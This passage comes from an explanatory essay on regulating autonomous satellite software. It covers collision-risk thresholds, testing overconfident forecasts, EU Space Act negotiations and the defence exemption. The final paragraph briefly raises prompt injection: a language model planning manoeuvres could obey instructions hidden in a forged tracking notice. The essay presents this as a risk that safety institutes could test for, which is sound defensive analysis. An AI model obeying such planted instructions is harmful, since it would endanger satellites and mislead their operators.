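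| 2,000 m | 1 in 83,000 | no |

The low figures in the last two rows are misleading. When tracking is very poor, the other satellite could be almost anywhere, so the calculated chance of a collision is small. A sensible operator would ask for better data before treating the risk as low.

Changing the satellite's speed by one centimetre per second half a day before the close approach shifts it about 1.3 kilometres along its path. If the true uncertainty is 350 metres and the move raises the miss distance to 1,500 metres, the risk falls to about 1 in 24 million. But the move uses fuel and interrupts the satellite's work, and the operator has to check the new path against those of other operators' satellites.

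Suppose the software is overconfident and puts the uncertainty at 150 metres. It would report a collision risk of 1 in 116,000 and would not move the satellite, although the real risk is 17 times higher. Testers can catch this overconfidence without waiting for a crash by comparing old forecasts with where the satellites went. If the software's figure were right, about 68 percent of the errors in each direction would be under 150 metres. With a true uncertainty of 350 metres, only about a third would be. A few hundred old forecasts would be enough to show the difference, far fewer than the 30,000 trials that an air-defence system might need.

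The threshold also has to suit the size of the fleet. If 1,000 satellites each have 20 close approaches a year with a collision risk just under 1 in 10,000, and none of them manoeuvres, the operator should expect about two collisions a year. Cutting the threshold to 1 in 100,000 reduces that to about one every five years. SpaceX used roughly this limit in Starlink's early years and has since tightened it.

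The software also needs data on the other satellite's planned movements. In September 2019 ESA moved its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus out of the way of a Starlink satellite after the collision risk rose above 1 in 1,000. SpaceX said a fault in its paging system had kept its staff from seeing the latest warnings. Two satellites whose automatic systems can't exchange plans could in principle move into each other's path. This is harder to prevent when a military operator keeps its satellite's orbit secret, even if the civilian software is good.

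### Who checks the software now

NASA mostly checks its own work. Its standards require more evidence for software that could kill a crew than for software that processes pictures, and a separate centre in West Virginia re-examines the most critical programs. That centre grew out of the response to the Challenger accident of 1986. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven astronauts, investigators again called for technical authority independent of the people running the flights. NASA had by then been a civilian agency for 45 years, but its separation from the Pentagon had not given it a sceptical reviewer of its safety arguments, which Britain's defence ministry also lacked with the Nimrod.

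European projects use standards from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which bind a supplier when a contract includes them. ECSS also issued an advisory handbook on machine learning in 2024. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the radios on private American satellites, has also asked how the owners will avoid collisions.

The European Commission proposed a more general law, the EU Space Act, in June 2025. Operators would need permission based on the safety, cybersecurity and environmental effects of their missions. According to *EU Space Act Update*, by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the Commission's version would give a technical body six months to check an application and the national authority twelve months in total to decide. The European Parliament's version would halve both periods and treat an application as approved if the authority missed its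 deadline. An operator could then launch a satellite with new autonomous software even if the examiners had not finished their review. Gleiss Lutz notes that the text does not settle what happens if a later review finds that the satellite breaks the rules.

AI is not a prominent subject in the negotiations. The May progress report, *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (Council of the EU, 2026), lists the changes and open questions without mentioning it. According to the report, technical specifications should build on United Nations guidelines, international standards and ECSS methods, so rules on AI could still enter through those. The Council, which represents the member states, also proposed in December 2025 to exclude companies that provide collision-avoidance services. If a satellite's owner did not move it because of such a company's software,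 the company would have no duties under the Act, although the owner would.

### The defence exemption in the EU Space Act

The Commission's draft law exempts satellites used exclusively for defence or national security, and those temporarily under military control. A satellite operator that rents some of its capacity to an army would still be covered because it also has civilian customers. If the army took control of the satellite in a crisis, the satellite would be exempt until that control ended. During that time, its software might have to make unusual manoeuvres among civilian satellites.

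Parliament would extend the exemption to data and services, and to satellites controlled by any defence or national security body. But it would also delete a sentence that lets each country judge whether a satellite qualifies.

Andrius Kubilius, the EU's commissioner for defence and space, made the best case for common rules in May 2026. According to Agence Europe's *Member States note progress on Space Act*, he argued that satellites with both civilian and military users should meet the same technical requirements as any others because they create the same danger of debris and collisions, and that different requirements would encourage people to get round the rules. The same danger exists with purely military satellites, which the Commission's draft excludes. Denmark's minister, Christina Egelund, wanted the requirements to apply very broadly to private and public activities, with an exemption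 for defence.

Secrecy is a better reason for the exemption than military effectiveness. Armies also want to protect their satellites, and a duty to avoid collisions seldom conflicts with a mission, but giving design documents and orbits to a civilian examiner might. The EU could address this by requiring defence ministries to meet the same collision limits and letting examiners with security clearance check compliance. National governments would probably resist, because they regard national security as their own responsibility. The compromise texts have instead tried to draw a clearer line between commercial and defence activity, according to the International Bar Association's *EU Space Act*.

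Granting one exemption can also lead to requests for others. The Journal of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Faces Legal Questions, U.S. Pushback* reports that the United States asked for an exemption for civil government missions similar to the military one, which would presumably help NASA. According to the law firm Heuking (2026), some objectors think gaps in the national security clause already endanger the whole law.

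The EU has not yet passed the law. Parliament's industry committee backed its version in November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years*, 2026), but EU governments rejected a third rewrite in December (SatNews, *EU Governments Reject Third Rewrite of Proposed EU Space Act*, 2026). The Commission wanted the rules to apply from 2030, and the Council would give some missions until eight years after the law takes effect. All the drafts exempt satellites already in orbit by the starting date.

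### One strategy for AI, space and defence

Some governments now plan investment in AI, space and defence together. In November 2025 Japan's government named 17 strategic fields for investment, and three of them are AI and semiconductors, aviation and space, and the defence industry. AI safety is not a separate field. Japan handles it mainly through its AI Safety Institute, which is part of a public agency for information technology, and a 2025 law that promotes AI and sets no fines. The list of fields does not settle whether satellites, missiles and chatbots should meet the same safety duties.

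The American law of 1958 combined a single strategy with separate organisations more deliberately. It required the president to draw up one comprehensive programme for all agencies, with advice from a council that included the heads of NASA, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. Day writes that almost every administration since has spoken of a "national space program" as if the civilian, military and intelligence parts were one, while the three went on duplicating one another's work. A shared strategy may help a government decide what to pay for, but it does not make anyone responsible for checking whether the results are safe.

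### Does space need a general AI safety body?

Heidy Khlaaf, Cole and Wilkinson, and Europe's rights groups were concerned with weapons, surveillance and policing when they called for a wider remit, so their arguments don't easily apply to a satellite avoiding debris. Kubilius's argument does apply, but he argues for common technical rules in orbit and doesn't address which body should test AI.

Specialist rules look better for most of the software described here. Collision avoidance has a measurable error, a threshold and years of old forecasts to test against, and the people who understand these work at space agencies and satellite companies. An expert on language models at AISI would have to learn orbital mechanics before they could help much. Missile warning also needs specialists, who must have security clearances and know well how officers react to an alarm at night.

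General-purpose models are the exception. When engineers ask Claude to plan a rover's route, or a satellite operator uses a language model to turn tracking notices into manoeuvres, the mission inherits the model's faults. Engineers can check each command in a simulator, as they did for Perseverance, but they are poorly equipped to discover that the model follows instructions hidden in a forged notice. AISI or CAISI could test for that flaw and warn the operator. A military operator would need the same warning, because debris from a collision could endanger its satellite too.
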